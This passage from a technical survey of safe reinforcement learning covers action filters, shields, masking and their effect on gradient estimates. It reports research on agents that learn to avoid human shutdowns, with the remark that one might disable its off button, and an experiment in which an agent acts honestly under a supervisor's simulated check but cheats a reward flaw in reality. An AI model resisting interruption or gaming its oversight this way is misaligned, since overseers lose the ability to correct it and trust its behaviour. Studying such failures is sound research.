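The argument about the two maxima still holds for the smaller set of actions, so the agent can converge on the best policy the filter permits. Neither more training nor a better algorithm can recover the missing 2, because the loss comes from the filter and not from a failure of the learning algorithm. An engineer who sees a filtered agent level off at 8 cannot tell from the learning curve alone whether the filter has disrupted learning or ruled out the better policy.

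How much an overly cautious filter lowers the best attainable return depends on which safe actions it blocks. The return is unaffected if the best policy never uses those actions, but blocking even one safe action can eliminate the whole return if that action is the only way to reach the goal. For this reason, Oh and colleagues advise using the most permissive filter available.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result for problems that allow a small probability of failure. Its filter uses an upper bound on the risk in each state. As this bound gets closer to the true risk, the best filtered policy gets closer to the best safe one. Better risk estimates can therefore recover some of the return lost when the filter is too cautious.

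A filter can also reduce the return of a policy that trained without one. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) bounds this loss by

√2 · γ · A · √δ / (1 − γ)²

where A is the size of the policy's largest advantage and δ limits how far the filter shifts the policy's action probabilities in any state, measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, A = 1 and δ = 0.01, it allows a loss of 12.7, although the return itself cannot exceed 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a bell-curve policy with projection, it says nothing at all. Projection can move half of the probability onto a single value, and the divergence is then infinite.

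### The filter in the environment or in the policy

The filtered decision process treats the filter as part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues proved that treating it as part of the policy gives the same optimal value. In both set-ups, the agent proposes an action based on the state, the filter maps the proposal to an executed action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The set-ups differ only in whether the policy's output is the proposal or the executed action, so the same proposals produce the same experience and return.

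To complete the proof, Markgraf and colleagues suppose that some policy with a built-in filter does better than every policy in the filtered environment. Every action that policy executes is safe, and the agent in the filtered environment can always make a proposal that the filter turns into the same action. The agent could therefore match that policy, which contradicts the supposition.

This result does not require the most permissive filter. For example, if the filter blocks medium speed, the best return is 8 in both set-ups. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two set-ups are equally good, and Oh and colleagues prove that with a perfect filter, the best policy in the first set-up is as good as the best safe policy. Together, the theorems imply that either set-up can in principle match the best safe policy if the filter is perfect. Markgraf and colleagues warn that this gives limited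 practical guidance, because algorithms rarely find an optimal policy when states and actions are continuous. Algorithms with deterministic policies can settle on different policies in the two set-ups.

### Overridden actions in Q-learning and Sarsa

Oh and colleagues want the agent to learn the best behaviour given the filter. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that a human sometimes overrides, and instead wanted the agent to learn as if nobody would ever override it again.

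In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Carrying boxes then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The shutdowns have biased its learning away from the task its owner wanted it to do. A more capable agent might learn to disable the off button.

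Orseau and Armstrong treat the override as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, so the algorithm records the executed action. Whether the override then affects learning depends on the target towards which the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, a) after each step. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic algorithms, use different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually executes next

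A problem with two states and γ = 0.5 shows the difference. In state 1, action A earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action B earns 0.9 and stays in state 1. In state 2, A also earns 1, but a human may force the agent to take B, which earns 0. Without overrides, always choosing A is worth 2, and staying in state 1 by choosing B is worth 1.8.

Suppose the agent's estimates are already correct for a world without overrides, so that in state 2 A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. The agent takes A in state 1, and in state 2 the human overrides its choice of A with B. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without the override, because the maximum does not depend on what the agent does next. Sarsa uses the executed action, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the human intervenes half the time, Sarsa's target averages 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 that B is worth in state 1. Sarsa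 therefore eventually prefers B in state 1 and avoids state 2, where the human intervenes. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy instead.

Their proof that Q-learning ignores overrides requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. The probability of an override can approach 1 over time but must not reach it too soon. An action filter blocks unsafe actions every time, so the proof does not apply to it. Suppose Q-learning controls the three-speed machine, records executed actions, and starts with an estimate of 20 for fast. The machine never runs fast, so this estimate never changes. The agent keeps preferring fast, the filter keeps substituting slow, and the return stays at 8, apart from occasional exploration. Gros and colleagues also object to combining projection with Q-learning.

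Recording the proposed action solves the problem here, because the estimate for fast then falls to 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, below the 10 for medium, and the agent learns to choose medium. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, point out more generally that recording the action before the override makes the override part of the environment. This requires the override to depend only on the state and what the policy does there, so it would not work for a supervisor who also checks how the policy behaves in other states.

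Langlois and Everitt tested such a supervisor. The agent could do a task in reality or in a simulation, and could do it honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If the agent chose reality, the supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the task if the policy cheated in the simulation. The algorithms recorded the actions that were executed. Each algorithm produced the same behaviour in all 100 runs. The Q-learning agent chose reality, tried to cheat and was repeatedly caught. The Sarsa agent chose the simulation and cheated there. The agent trained with an evolutionary algorithm, which compares whole policies by their total reward, earned the most reward by acting honestly in the simulation and cheating in reality.

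They also constructed an override under which Sarsa has no solution to converge to. It takes effect only when the policy chooses one particular action with certainty, so no policy is the best response to its own estimates. The example depends on the override reacting to the policy's whole probability distribution over actions, which a filter that checks only the state and the proposed action does not do.

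### Training time and neural networks

Even when these theorems apply, they do not establish how long learning will take. Suppose a state has 1,000 possible actions, of which ten are safe, and one of those ten is best. An agent that explores uniformly behind a fallback filter proposes the best action once in 1,000 visits on average. If a mask removes the unsafe actions, the agent proposes it once in ten visits. The best return is the same in both cases, but with the fallback filter the agent needs about a hundred times as many visits to try the best action. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work, although filtered training in their simulations converged at least as well as unfiltered training.

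The theorems also don't guarantee a good return during training. If every action the agent proposes early on is unsafe, a filter with a fixed fallback makes it repeat one action, and it learns nothing about the others until its proposals change. The agent stays safe during this time but may do nothing useful.

The convergence claim also adds nothing to existing proofs about algorithms without a filter. Oh and colleagues cite convergence proofs for Q-learning with a table of values, for one class of actor-critic algorithms, and for an idealised form of soft actor-critic, the algorithm in their experiments. The theorem does not provide a convergence proof for an algorithm with a large neural network if none exists without the filter.

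Neural networks usually learn by following a gradient, and action aliasing can prevent the gradient from leading to an optimal policy even when one exists. In the earlier projection example, if the best action is (0, 0) and a deterministic policy with an accurate critic proposes (3, 0), the gradient towards the best action is zero, even though the filter would let that action through unchanged.

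## Analysis of the policy gradient when actions are corrected

When a filter replaces the policy's unsafe actions with safe ones, whether training finds the best policy for use with that filter depends partly on how the algorithm estimates the gradient. The estimate can be wrong because the formula uses the policy's action where it should use the filter's, or the reverse, or because the filter removes part of the gradient that the policy needs to follow.

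### Recording the proposed or the executed action

The score form multiplies an advantage by a score, ∇ log π(a | s; θ), and with a filter each factor could refer to either action. Gros and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased when the advantage belongs to the executed action and the score to the proposed one:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(s, φ(s, a)) · ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

Here a is the proposal, φ(s, a) is what the filter makes of it, and A is the advantage under the filtered policy.

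Suppose an action is a single number, safe up to 1, and the policy draws it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Projection replaces every proposal above 1 with 1. The reward is always 1, so no change to the policy can raise the return and the true gradient is 0. The score with respect to the mean is the action minus the mean, and for proposed actions it averages 0, which matches the true gradient. If the algorithm computes the score from the executed actions instead, it treats the 15.9% of proposals above the limit as 1, although they average 1.525. The average score falls to −0.083 per sample, and the update moves the mean away from the limit even though this doesn't improve the return. A larger batch reduces the noise in this estimate but doesn't remove the bias of −0.083.

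Subtracting the average reward would remove the error here, but only because every advantage would then be 0. In general, with a standard deviation of 1, the error equals minus the advantage of the limit action, times the average amount by which the filter reduces a proposal. For example, if the mean is 2, so that 84% of proposals are unsafe, and the reward is 1 below the limit and 0 at it, the true gradient is −0.242, which moves the mean back towards the safe actions. Scoring the executed actions gives −0.070 even with the average reward subtracted, so the mean moves back at less than a third of the correct speed.

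The problem arises because the executed actions no longer follow a bell curve. With the mean at 0, 15.9% of them equal exactly 1, which puts a spike of probability at the limit. The bell curve's formula instead gives a density of 0.242 at that point, which is not the probability of the spike and changes differently when the mean moves. When actions consist of two numbers and the safe set is circular, the correction moves whole lines of proposed actions to single points on the circle, and the resulting distribution usually has no formula.

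Gros and colleagues avoid this problem by first softening the projection with a barrier term that grows without bound near the limit, so that each proposal maps to a different executed action slightly inside the safe set. The density of an executed action is then the density of its proposal times a factor for how much the filter squeezes the space around that proposal. This factor depends on the filter but not on θ, so it disappears from the gradient of the log density, leaving only the score of the proposal. Letting the barrier term shrink to zero gives the result for the hard projection.

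The argument fails if the filter depends on θ. Some predictive filters plan several steps ahead and choose the correction partly to keep the later steps close to what the policy would do. Updating the policy then changes the filter too, and Gros and colleagues say that such filters need more elaborate techniques. They tested the simple rule on one small simulated system, whose state had to stay within a circle, but did not compare it with the biased estimator. The size of the bias in a realistic task remains an empirical question.

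A version of the rule was already known for motors. Simulated robots have torque limits, and software usually clips any larger command to the limit, which is a projection onto an interval. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, proved that scoring the unclipped command gives an unbiased but needlessly noisy gradient estimate. All commands above the limit have the same effect, so the estimator can replace their individual scores with one shared score, the gradient of the logarithm of the total probability of exceeding the limit. In the example with mean 0, this shared score is 1.525. Multiplied by the 15.9% probability of exceeding the limit, it contributes 0.242, which cancels the −0.242 from the unclipped samples.

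The reduction in variance depends on how often the policy's actions cross the limit. With a constant reward of 1, the shared score reduces the variance by 3% when the policy's mean is one standard deviation inside the limit, 18% when it is on the limit and 53% when it is one standard deviation outside. In experiments with 50 random seeds each, using the shared score raised PPO's average return over ten million steps of humanoid training from 3,107 to 3,650. On a task where the humanoid has to stand up, PPO did slightly worse with it (101,826 against 105,290). On a toy problem, the gain nearly vanished when each update used 100 samples instead of 5, as expected of a method that only removes noise.

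Fujita and Maeda allow the action limits to vary with the state, so their estimator also works with a filter that restricts each component of the action separately. It does not cover a limit on a combination of components, such as u1 + u2 ≤ 1. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the method to a broader family of estimators and gives a stronger guarantee of variance reduction.

Designers mostly follow the unbiased convention. Krasowski and colleagues list eight general-purpose projection methods, seven of which record the proposed action, four of them with a correction penalty. They also describe a scheme that stores two records whenever the filter intervenes, one with the proposed action and a penalty, and the other with the executed action and the plain reward.

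Recording executed actions is sound for an off-policy critic that only has to evaluate executed actions. It causes problems if the policy update uses the critic's slope at an unsafe proposal such as (3, 0), because the critic has no data there and can only extrapolate. Masking by rescaling increases the mismatch between proposed and executed actions, because it changes safe outputs too.

### The gradient through a projection

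For the deterministic form of the policy gradient, we need to ask instead how far the executed action moves when the policy's output changes slightly.

Take a limit of the form n · a ≤ b, where n is a vector of length 1 pointing straight out of the safe set. If a proposal breaks the limit, projection subtracts the excess along n:

φ(a) = a − (n · a − b) n

Differentiating this with respect to a gives the matrix

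M = I − n nᵀ

where I leaves a vector unchanged and n nᵀ picks out its component along n. Multiplying by M therefore deletes the component that points straight at the limit and keeps whatever runs alongside it. Gros and colleagues write the same matrix as N Nᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular directions of length 1 along the limit. The correct gradient for the filtered policy is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇μ(s; θ) · M · ∇ₐQ(s, a) ], with a = φ(s, μ(s; θ))

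If the proposal is safe, M is just I and the formula is the usual one.

In the running example, the limit is u1 ≤ 1, so n = (1, 0) and M turns any vector (x, y) into (0, y). The policy proposes (3, 0) and the filter executes (1, 0). Suppose the reward is −(u1 − 0.5)² − (u2 − 2)², which is highest at the safe action (0.5, 2), and the task ends after one step, so Q equals the reward. The gradient of Q at (1, 0) is (−1, 4), so lowering u1 and raising u2 would both increase the reward. M turns this gradient into (0, 4), so training raises u2 to 2 but leaves the proposed u1 at 3. The agent then executes (1, 2) for a reward of −0.25, whereas (0.5, 2) would give 0.

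This gradient is correct. Changing the proposal from (3, 0) to (2.9, 0) leaves the return unchanged, because both proposals are corrected to (1, 0). The return improves only once u1 falls below 1, and the gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to the proposal. Nothing in this state brings u1 back, though updates made for other states may do so by chance, because a neural network shares its parameters between states.

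When several limits are active at once, the projection removes more of the gradient. If u2 also had to stay at or below 1, the proposal (3, 3) would project to the corner (1, 1), and M would remove the whole gradient. A curved limit also shrinks the part of the gradient that remains. Suppose the safe set is a circle of radius 1 and the proposal lies 3 units from its centre. Moving the proposal sideways by 0.3 moves the executed action by about 0.1, so M multiplies the sideways component by a third.

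Gros and colleagues warn that leaving out M generally biases an algorithm's gradient. But in the example, the biased gradient works better. It stays at −1 in the u1 direction while the proposal is unsafe, so with a step size of 0.1 the policy reaches the limit after 20 steps and then continues to the best action.

That is luck, because it depends on where the best action lies. If the reward were highest at u1 = 3, the slope at the limit would be +4 and the proposal would drift outwards indefinitely without changing the return. Shared parameters can make things worse. If a single parameter raises u1 and u2 by the same amount, the true slope of the return is 4, while the estimate without M is −1 + 4 = 3, which still has the right sign. If the slope in u1 were −6 instead, the estimate would be −2, and the update would lower the return.

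A deterministic policy also needs exploration to measure the critic's slope, because its advantage is 0 at the one action it chooses. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) shows that hard constraints distort this exploration and that, in theory, the standard method needs corrections for the distortion.

Suppose a one-dimensional action u is at its upper limit of 1 and the reward is −(u − 0.5)², so the true slope is −1. Noise can only lower the executed action. Some steps overshoot the best action at 0.5, which makes lowering the action look less beneficial than it is. If the critic fits the advantage with a straight line through the policy's own action, the estimated slope is −0.2 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and −0.84 when it is 0.1. *Bias Correction in Deterministic Policy Gradient Using Robust MPC* (2021) proves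 that, for policies based on a robust predictive controller with projected exploration, the estimate converges to the true gradient as the exploration gets small. However, smaller steps make the slope harder to measure when the returns are noisy.

### Action aliasing and the flat critic

When the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm does not differentiate through the projection, so M never appears. The direction is instead lost in the critic. Markgraf and colleagues prove this in two steps for any convex safe set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

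If a line runs straight out of the safe set from a point on its boundary, every unsafe action on the line projects back to that point. These actions are aliases of one another, and at a corner they fill a wedge. Aliases lead to the same next state and the same distribution of rewards, so an exact critic must give them the same value. In the example, (1, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 0) all have the value −4.25. The critic is flat in the u1 direction, and its gradient at (3, 0) is (0, 4).

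This is the same vector that the projection matrix produced. The two must match when the critics are exact, because the value of a proposed action is the value of its projection, and differentiating that value by the chain rule introduces the factor M. Moving the filter from the policy to the environment only changes which factor of the product contains the zero.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state, where the best action was safe. They trained a critic on random actions, then improved a deterministic policy for 50 steps. When the filter was part of the environment, the policy's proposed actions settled outside the safe set, and projecting them did not give the best action. When the filter was part of the policy, the proposed actions made no progress perpendicular to the limit. In a navigation task with obstacles, the policy with the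 built-in filter got stuck at a corner of its safe set.

Learned critics are never exact, and their errors can help here because a neural network tends to round off the sharp bend where the true value goes flat. For example, if a critic replaces each value with the average over half a unit on either side in the u1 direction, its slope at u1 = 1.2 is −0.21, while the true slope is 0. That is enough to bring the policy back inside the limit. At u1 = 3, the same critic is still flat because the averaging does not reach back to the limit. A real network's errors may also give the slope the wrong sign.

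This softening does not occur when the filter is part of the policy. The matrix M comes from the geometry of the safe set, so the deletion is exact even when the critic is poor. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more damage in this case, and their simulations confirmed this for deterministic policies.

The flat region is less of a problem for stochastic policies because some of their proposals land inside the safe set, but the benefit may be very small. If the policy draws u1 from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, only 2.3% of proposals are safe, and these provide all the information about what happens below the limit. The gradient with respect to the mean of u1 is then −0.006, which has the right sign but is usually too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

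For one group of stochastic algorithms, the placement of the filter makes no difference at all. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard on-policy method, learns a state-value critic V(s), which does not take an action as input. It estimates the advantage from one-step errors of the form

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds up the errors from later steps with decreasing weights. Suppose the agent proposes 3, the filter executes 1, and the reward is 0.6. If V is 5 in both states and γ = 0.9, then δ = 0.6 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.1, whichever action the algorithm believes it took. The only place where the action enters is the score, and Gros and colleagues' rule requires the score of the proposal in both set-ups. The two therefore make identical updates.

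Markgraf and colleagues prove that if two policies start from the same parameters, and only one is trained by differentiating through the projection, they stay identical throughout training. Differentiating through the projection therefore has no benefit in A2C. The proof does not cover PPO or soft actor-critic, which modify the basic policy gradient.

### Three ways to restore the lost direction

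All three common remedies make unsafe proposals distinguishable by charging for the distance between the proposed and executed actions. The charge is

h(s, a) = w ‖a − φ(s, a)‖²

where w is a weight and the double bars stand for distance. It is 0 for a safe proposal.

The correction penalty subtracts h from the reward and suits a filter in the environment. The critic then estimates the ordinary return minus all future penalties, and the policy gradient becomes

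∇J(θ) = E[ ∇μ(s; θ) · ∇ₐ(Q(s, a) − Q_pen(s, a)) ]

where Q_pen is the expected discounted sum of penalties. The algorithm does not need to learn the two parts separately.

With w = 0.5, the penalty on the proposal (3, 0) is 0.5 × 2² = 2. Its slope in the u1 direction is 2 × 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 2, and subtracting this slope changes the gradient from (0, 4) to (−2, 4). The u1 component shrinks in magnitude as the proposal approaches the limit, to −1 at u1 = 2 and −0.1 at u1 = 1.1. With a step size of 0.1, u1 reaches 1.01 after 50 steps. With an exact gradient, u1 would keep approaching the limit without crossing it, but a little noise or a slightly rounded critic moves the proposal across, and the reward's own slope then moves it to 0.5.

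The price is a different objective whenever the policy's noise keeps some proposals unsafe. Let the reward equal the executed action, with a limit of 1, and let the policy draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean that maximises reward minus penalty depends heavily on w:

| Weight w | Best mean | Unsafe proposals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rises without limit | approach 100% | approaches 1 |
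| 0.5 | 1.22 | 67% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 25% | 0.59 |

Without a penalty, the policy relies completely on the filter to prevent unsafe actions. A large penalty weight keeps the policy well away from unsafe actions but reduces reward considerably. The reduction is smaller if training can also lower the exploration noise.

A penalty also changes how Fujita and Maeda's noise reduction applies. Proposed actions beyond the limit no longer earn the same reward, so giving them a shared score would erase the difference the penalty was meant to create. When the reward depends on the unclipped action, Fujita and Maeda use the individual scores for the immediate reward and the shared score only for later rewards.

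A penalty in the reward does not solve the problem when the filter is in the policy. The critic there evaluates executed actions, so it cannot tell aliased proposals apart. Even if the critic did learn something about the penalty, M would delete the pull towards the limit before it reached the parameters. The usual remedy is to leave the critic alone and subtract the distance directly in the policy's objective:

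∇J(θ) = E[ ∇μ(s; θ) · M · ∇ₐQ(s, φ(s, μ(s; θ))) − ∇h(s, μ(s; θ)) ]

The last gradient is with respect to θ. In the example, the first term still gives (0, 4) and the distance term adds (−2, 0), so the total is still (−2, 4). For a stochastic policy, the algorithm can apply the distance term to the mean of the bell curve.

This distance term depends only on the present state. Suppose a safe action now leads to a state where the policy will propose something 2 units beyond the limit. With w = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a penalty in the reward lowers the value of the present action by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 because of that future correction, while the distance term does not penalise the present action at all. The two remedies therefore have different objectives, and the proof that both placements of the filter have the same optimal value no longer applies. The distance term's gradient is also zero once the proposal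 reaches the limit, so the term cannot by itself move the policy to a better action within the limit.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate penalty critic to remove this difference. It is a second network that estimates Q_pen for proposed actions, and they train it towards the target

h(s, a) + γ Q_pen(s′, a′)

where a′ is what the policy proposes in the next state. The policy gradient is then

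∇J(θ) = E[ ∇μ · M · ∇Q(s, φ(s, a)) ] − E[ ∇μ · ∇Q_pen(s, a) ], with a = μ(s; θ)

The gradient of the penalty critic Q_pen does not pass through the projection, so M cannot remove it. If the episode ends after this step, Q_pen at (3, 0) is 2, its slope in the u1 direction is 2, and the total is again (−2, 4). If the episode continues, Q_pen also includes future corrections, as a penalty in the reward would. Its gradient can therefore be nonzero inside the safe set when an action near the limit tends to lead to corrections later.

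The penalty critic discourages actions that may lead to later corrections, even if they are safe and useful, which is a disadvantage when the best route runs along the limit. The distance term did better in the navigation task, where the best actions lay at the limit, while the penalty critic did better in the other three simulated tasks. The penalty critic also requires training another network, and its training is sensitive to w.

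A2C's critic estimates state values, so the filter's placement doesn't matter. Adding the penalty to the reward has the same effect in A2C as using a penalty critic, and is simpler.

### Projecting the best action of a critic

Gros and colleagues also concluded that projection is generally harmful in Q-learning, where the agent has no separate policy network and picks the action with the highest Q-value. Oh and colleagues set out to refute the belief that filters limit final performance, and they cite this work as one of its sources. Both results are correct, because they concern different critics.

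Keep the limit u1 ≤ 1, and let the reward for a one-step task be

−[(u1 − 3)² + u2² + 1.6(u1 − 3)u2]

Suppose the agent records executed actions, so all its data come from the safe set, and its critic is a quadratic function. With enough data, the critic learns the reward formula exactly. The critic's maximum is then at (3, 0), an action the agent has never executed, with a predicted reward of 0. The filter projects (3, 0) to (1, 0), where the reward is −4, but the best safe action is (1, 1.6), which earns −1.44.

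Projection misses the best safe action because the closest safe action need not be the most valuable one. The term 1.6(u1 − 3)u2 makes the best value of u2 depend on u1, so u2 should rise to compensate when the limit lowers u1 from 3 to 1, but projection leaves u2 unchanged. More data would not help, since the critic is already perfectly accurate on every safe action.

Gros and colleagues propose searching for the highest Q-value among the safe actions only. The algorithm must apply the same restriction to the maximum in its learning target. The agent then finds (1, 1.6) directly and needs no projection. But it must optimise over the critic at every step, which may be harder than finding the nearest safe action if the critic is a neural network.

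Oh and colleagues keep the projection but train on different records. Their learner records proposals, the same remedy that worked for Q-learning on the three-speed machine. The critic therefore learns the value of proposing an action, including whatever the filter does to it:

| Proposal | Executed action | Critic trained on executed actions | Critic trained on proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | −4 |
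| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −4 | −4 |
| (3, 1.6) | (1, 1.6) | −2.56 | −1.44 |
| (1, 1.6) | (1, 1.6) | −1.44 | −1.44 |

The critic trained on proposals gives its highest value, −1.44, to every proposal with u2 = 1.6 and u1 of at least 1. The filter turns all of these into (1, 1.6), so the agent can choose any of them and still execute the best safe action. The critic gives (3, 0) a lower value because the agent has made that proposal and received −4.

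The disagreement is therefore about an algorithm that chooses an action as though there were no filter and projects it afterwards. Gros and colleagues show that this can fail, and Oh and colleagues' theorem does not cover it because their agent learns with the filter in the loop. The two papers agree on stochastic policy gradients, since recording the proposed action with the filtered outcome is what Gros and colleagues' unbiased formula requires.

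Aliasing is harmless in this example. At (3, 0), the slope of the critic trained on proposals is (0, 3.2), so even a deterministic policy that follows the gradient raises u2 to 1.6 and executes the best safe action. The proposed u1 stays at 3, but the executed u1 is at the limit, which is its best safe value.

With the earlier reward, −(u1 − 0.5)² − (u2 − 2)², the same kind of critic has its maximum inside the safe set, at (0.5, 2). An algorithm that compares values across the whole range of proposals will find it. But a deterministic policy that has reached (3, 2) by following the gradient is on a plateau with a value of −0.25. An exact critic has zero gradient there, so the policy will not move unless the designer adds a correction penalty.

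## Experiments with discrete actions: shields and masks

When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as four directions in a grid, a filter can avoid action aliasing by removing unsafe actions from the list. Researchers have tested such filters in grid worlds, video games and small simulated machines. Learning was usually as fast or faster with a correct filter that stayed the same throughout training. Problems arose when the algorithm computed its gradient from the wrong probabilities, when the filter missed some unsafe actions, or when the filter changed during training.

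### How to build a shield

A shield needs a safety rule and a model of what the environment might do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a hot-water tank as an example. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, but it is not told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

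The shield can ignore the heater. It treats the model as a game in which the controller works the valve and the environment picks the worst possible flows. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to solve such a game by working backwards:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as dangerous.
2. Mark every other state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can force a move to a dangerous state.
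3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The unmarked states are those from which the agent can stay safe forever. In each of them, the shield allows every action that cannot lead to a marked state.

Opening the tank's valve could add 6 litres before the controller may close it again. From 94 litres the level could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield allows it only at 4 litres or more. The full game has 602 states, and the computer built the shield in less than a second. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, so the tank can still overflow if 3 litres per second can flow in.

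A worst-case game is too strict when every action carries some small risk, as for a drone in gusty wind. A probabilistic shield instead calculates the risk of each action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from there. Suppose an action takes a robot to the edge of a pit with probability 0.1, where m is 0.2, and otherwise to a place where m is 0.01. Its risk is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows the action, and one with a threshold of 0.01 blocks it. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones.

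Designers usually calculate the risk over a limited number of steps, because over unlimited time even a tiny risk per step makes a violation nearly certain. The threshold also applies to each step separately. If an action carries a 4% risk each time and a safe alternative is always available, a shield with a 5% threshold allows the risky action every time. An agent that takes it 20 times has a 56% chance of at least one violation. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but say that shields which count risks already taken tend to be over-cautious and hard to compute.

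### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which amounts to masking. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, and there are versions of PPO and deep Q-learning (which estimates Q-values with a neural network) that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a trained policy, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that its corrections may bias the learning signal.

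Alshiekh and colleagues tried to limit this problem by updating more than one estimate after a correction. Their learner updates the executed action with the reward it earned, and the blocked proposal with either the same reward or a punishment. Without this second update, Q-learning could keep proposing an action whose value it overestimates, as in the example of the three-speed machine. The agent can also submit a ranked list, from which the shield executes the first safe action. If a list contains three actions and all are unsafe, the learner can update four estimates after one step, because it also updates the action the shield executes instead. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action, which suits Q-learning if the blocked proposal also gets an update. Gros and colleagues showed that recording the executed action would be wrong for the score form of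 the policy gradient.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of task:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order. In a 9 × 9 grid it had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15 × 9 grid it had to avoid walls and a moving opponent. The computer built the shields in 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded learners ever had negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.
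- **Driving.** A simulated car drove round a block, choosing among eight headings with a deep Q-network. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car never crashed, and its reward rose faster.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without divers. The learning curve was much the same with and without the shield.
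- **The water tank.** Q-learning and Sarsa both found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but they found it much sooner with it.

These results count against the idea that blocking actions generally disrupts learning. They do not show how much of the faster learning came from avoiding bad actions, because in the grid worlds the shielded learner also made more updates per step. The number of actions ranked and the penalty for corrections also seem to matter. In the 15 × 9 grid, only the learner that ranked three actions and was not penalised for corrections found the best path, while those that proposed one action or were penalised settled on worse ones. A penalty can help a deterministic policy when its critic is flat, because the policy learns from the critic's slope. A learner with a table of Q-values compares actions directly, so it does not have this problem.

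Alshiekh and colleagues made the convergence argument for a fixed filter before Oh and colleagues did, but their argument requires that the learner can observe the shield's memory. The tank's shield has to record when the valve last moved, because it blocks a request to close the valve one second after opening but may allow the same request two seconds later. A learner that observes only the water level would get different results from the same proposal in what looks like the same state.

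### Masking and its gradient

A policy network for discrete actions usually outputs one number per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. To block an action, the software replaces its logit with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before applying the softmax. In the earlier example, blocking the first action changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

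The policy gradient must use these new probabilities too. With a softmax, the score with respect to the chosen action's logit is 1 minus its probability, and the score for every other logit is minus that action's probability. If the agent takes the second action, the two sets of probabilities give different scores:

| Probabilities in the gradient | First logit (blocked) | Second logit (chosen) | Third logit |
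|---|---|---|---|
| Masked: 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Original: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that computing the gradient with the mask applied gives the true gradient of the policy that chose the action. In a given state, the mask either leaves each logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the standard policy gradient theorem applies.

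Using the original probabilities gives a biased estimate of the gradient. Suppose both safe actions earn a reward of 1, so the true gradient is zero. The agent takes the second action 60% of the time and the third 40% of the time, and the scores from the original probabilities average −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The update therefore favours the second action over the third, although they are equally good.

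Subtracting the average reward removes this bias, as it did in the earlier example with a bell curve. For a softmax, this holds even when the actions earn different rewards, as long as the advantages average exactly zero under the masked policy. Advantages estimated with a learned critic rarely do. Even with an exact critic, each sample pushes the blocked action's logit up or down, and these pushes cancel only on average. That logit has no effect on behaviour in this state, but the network uses the same parameters for other states, so the noise can affect behaviour there.

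### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared these methods in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game. The agent had to order a worker to harvest resources and bring them to a base, and it received a reward of 1 for each harvest and each delivery. Every command named a square on the map, but usually only two squares held a unit the agent could command. A randomly chosen square was valid with probability 2/16 on the smallest map and 2/576 on the largest.

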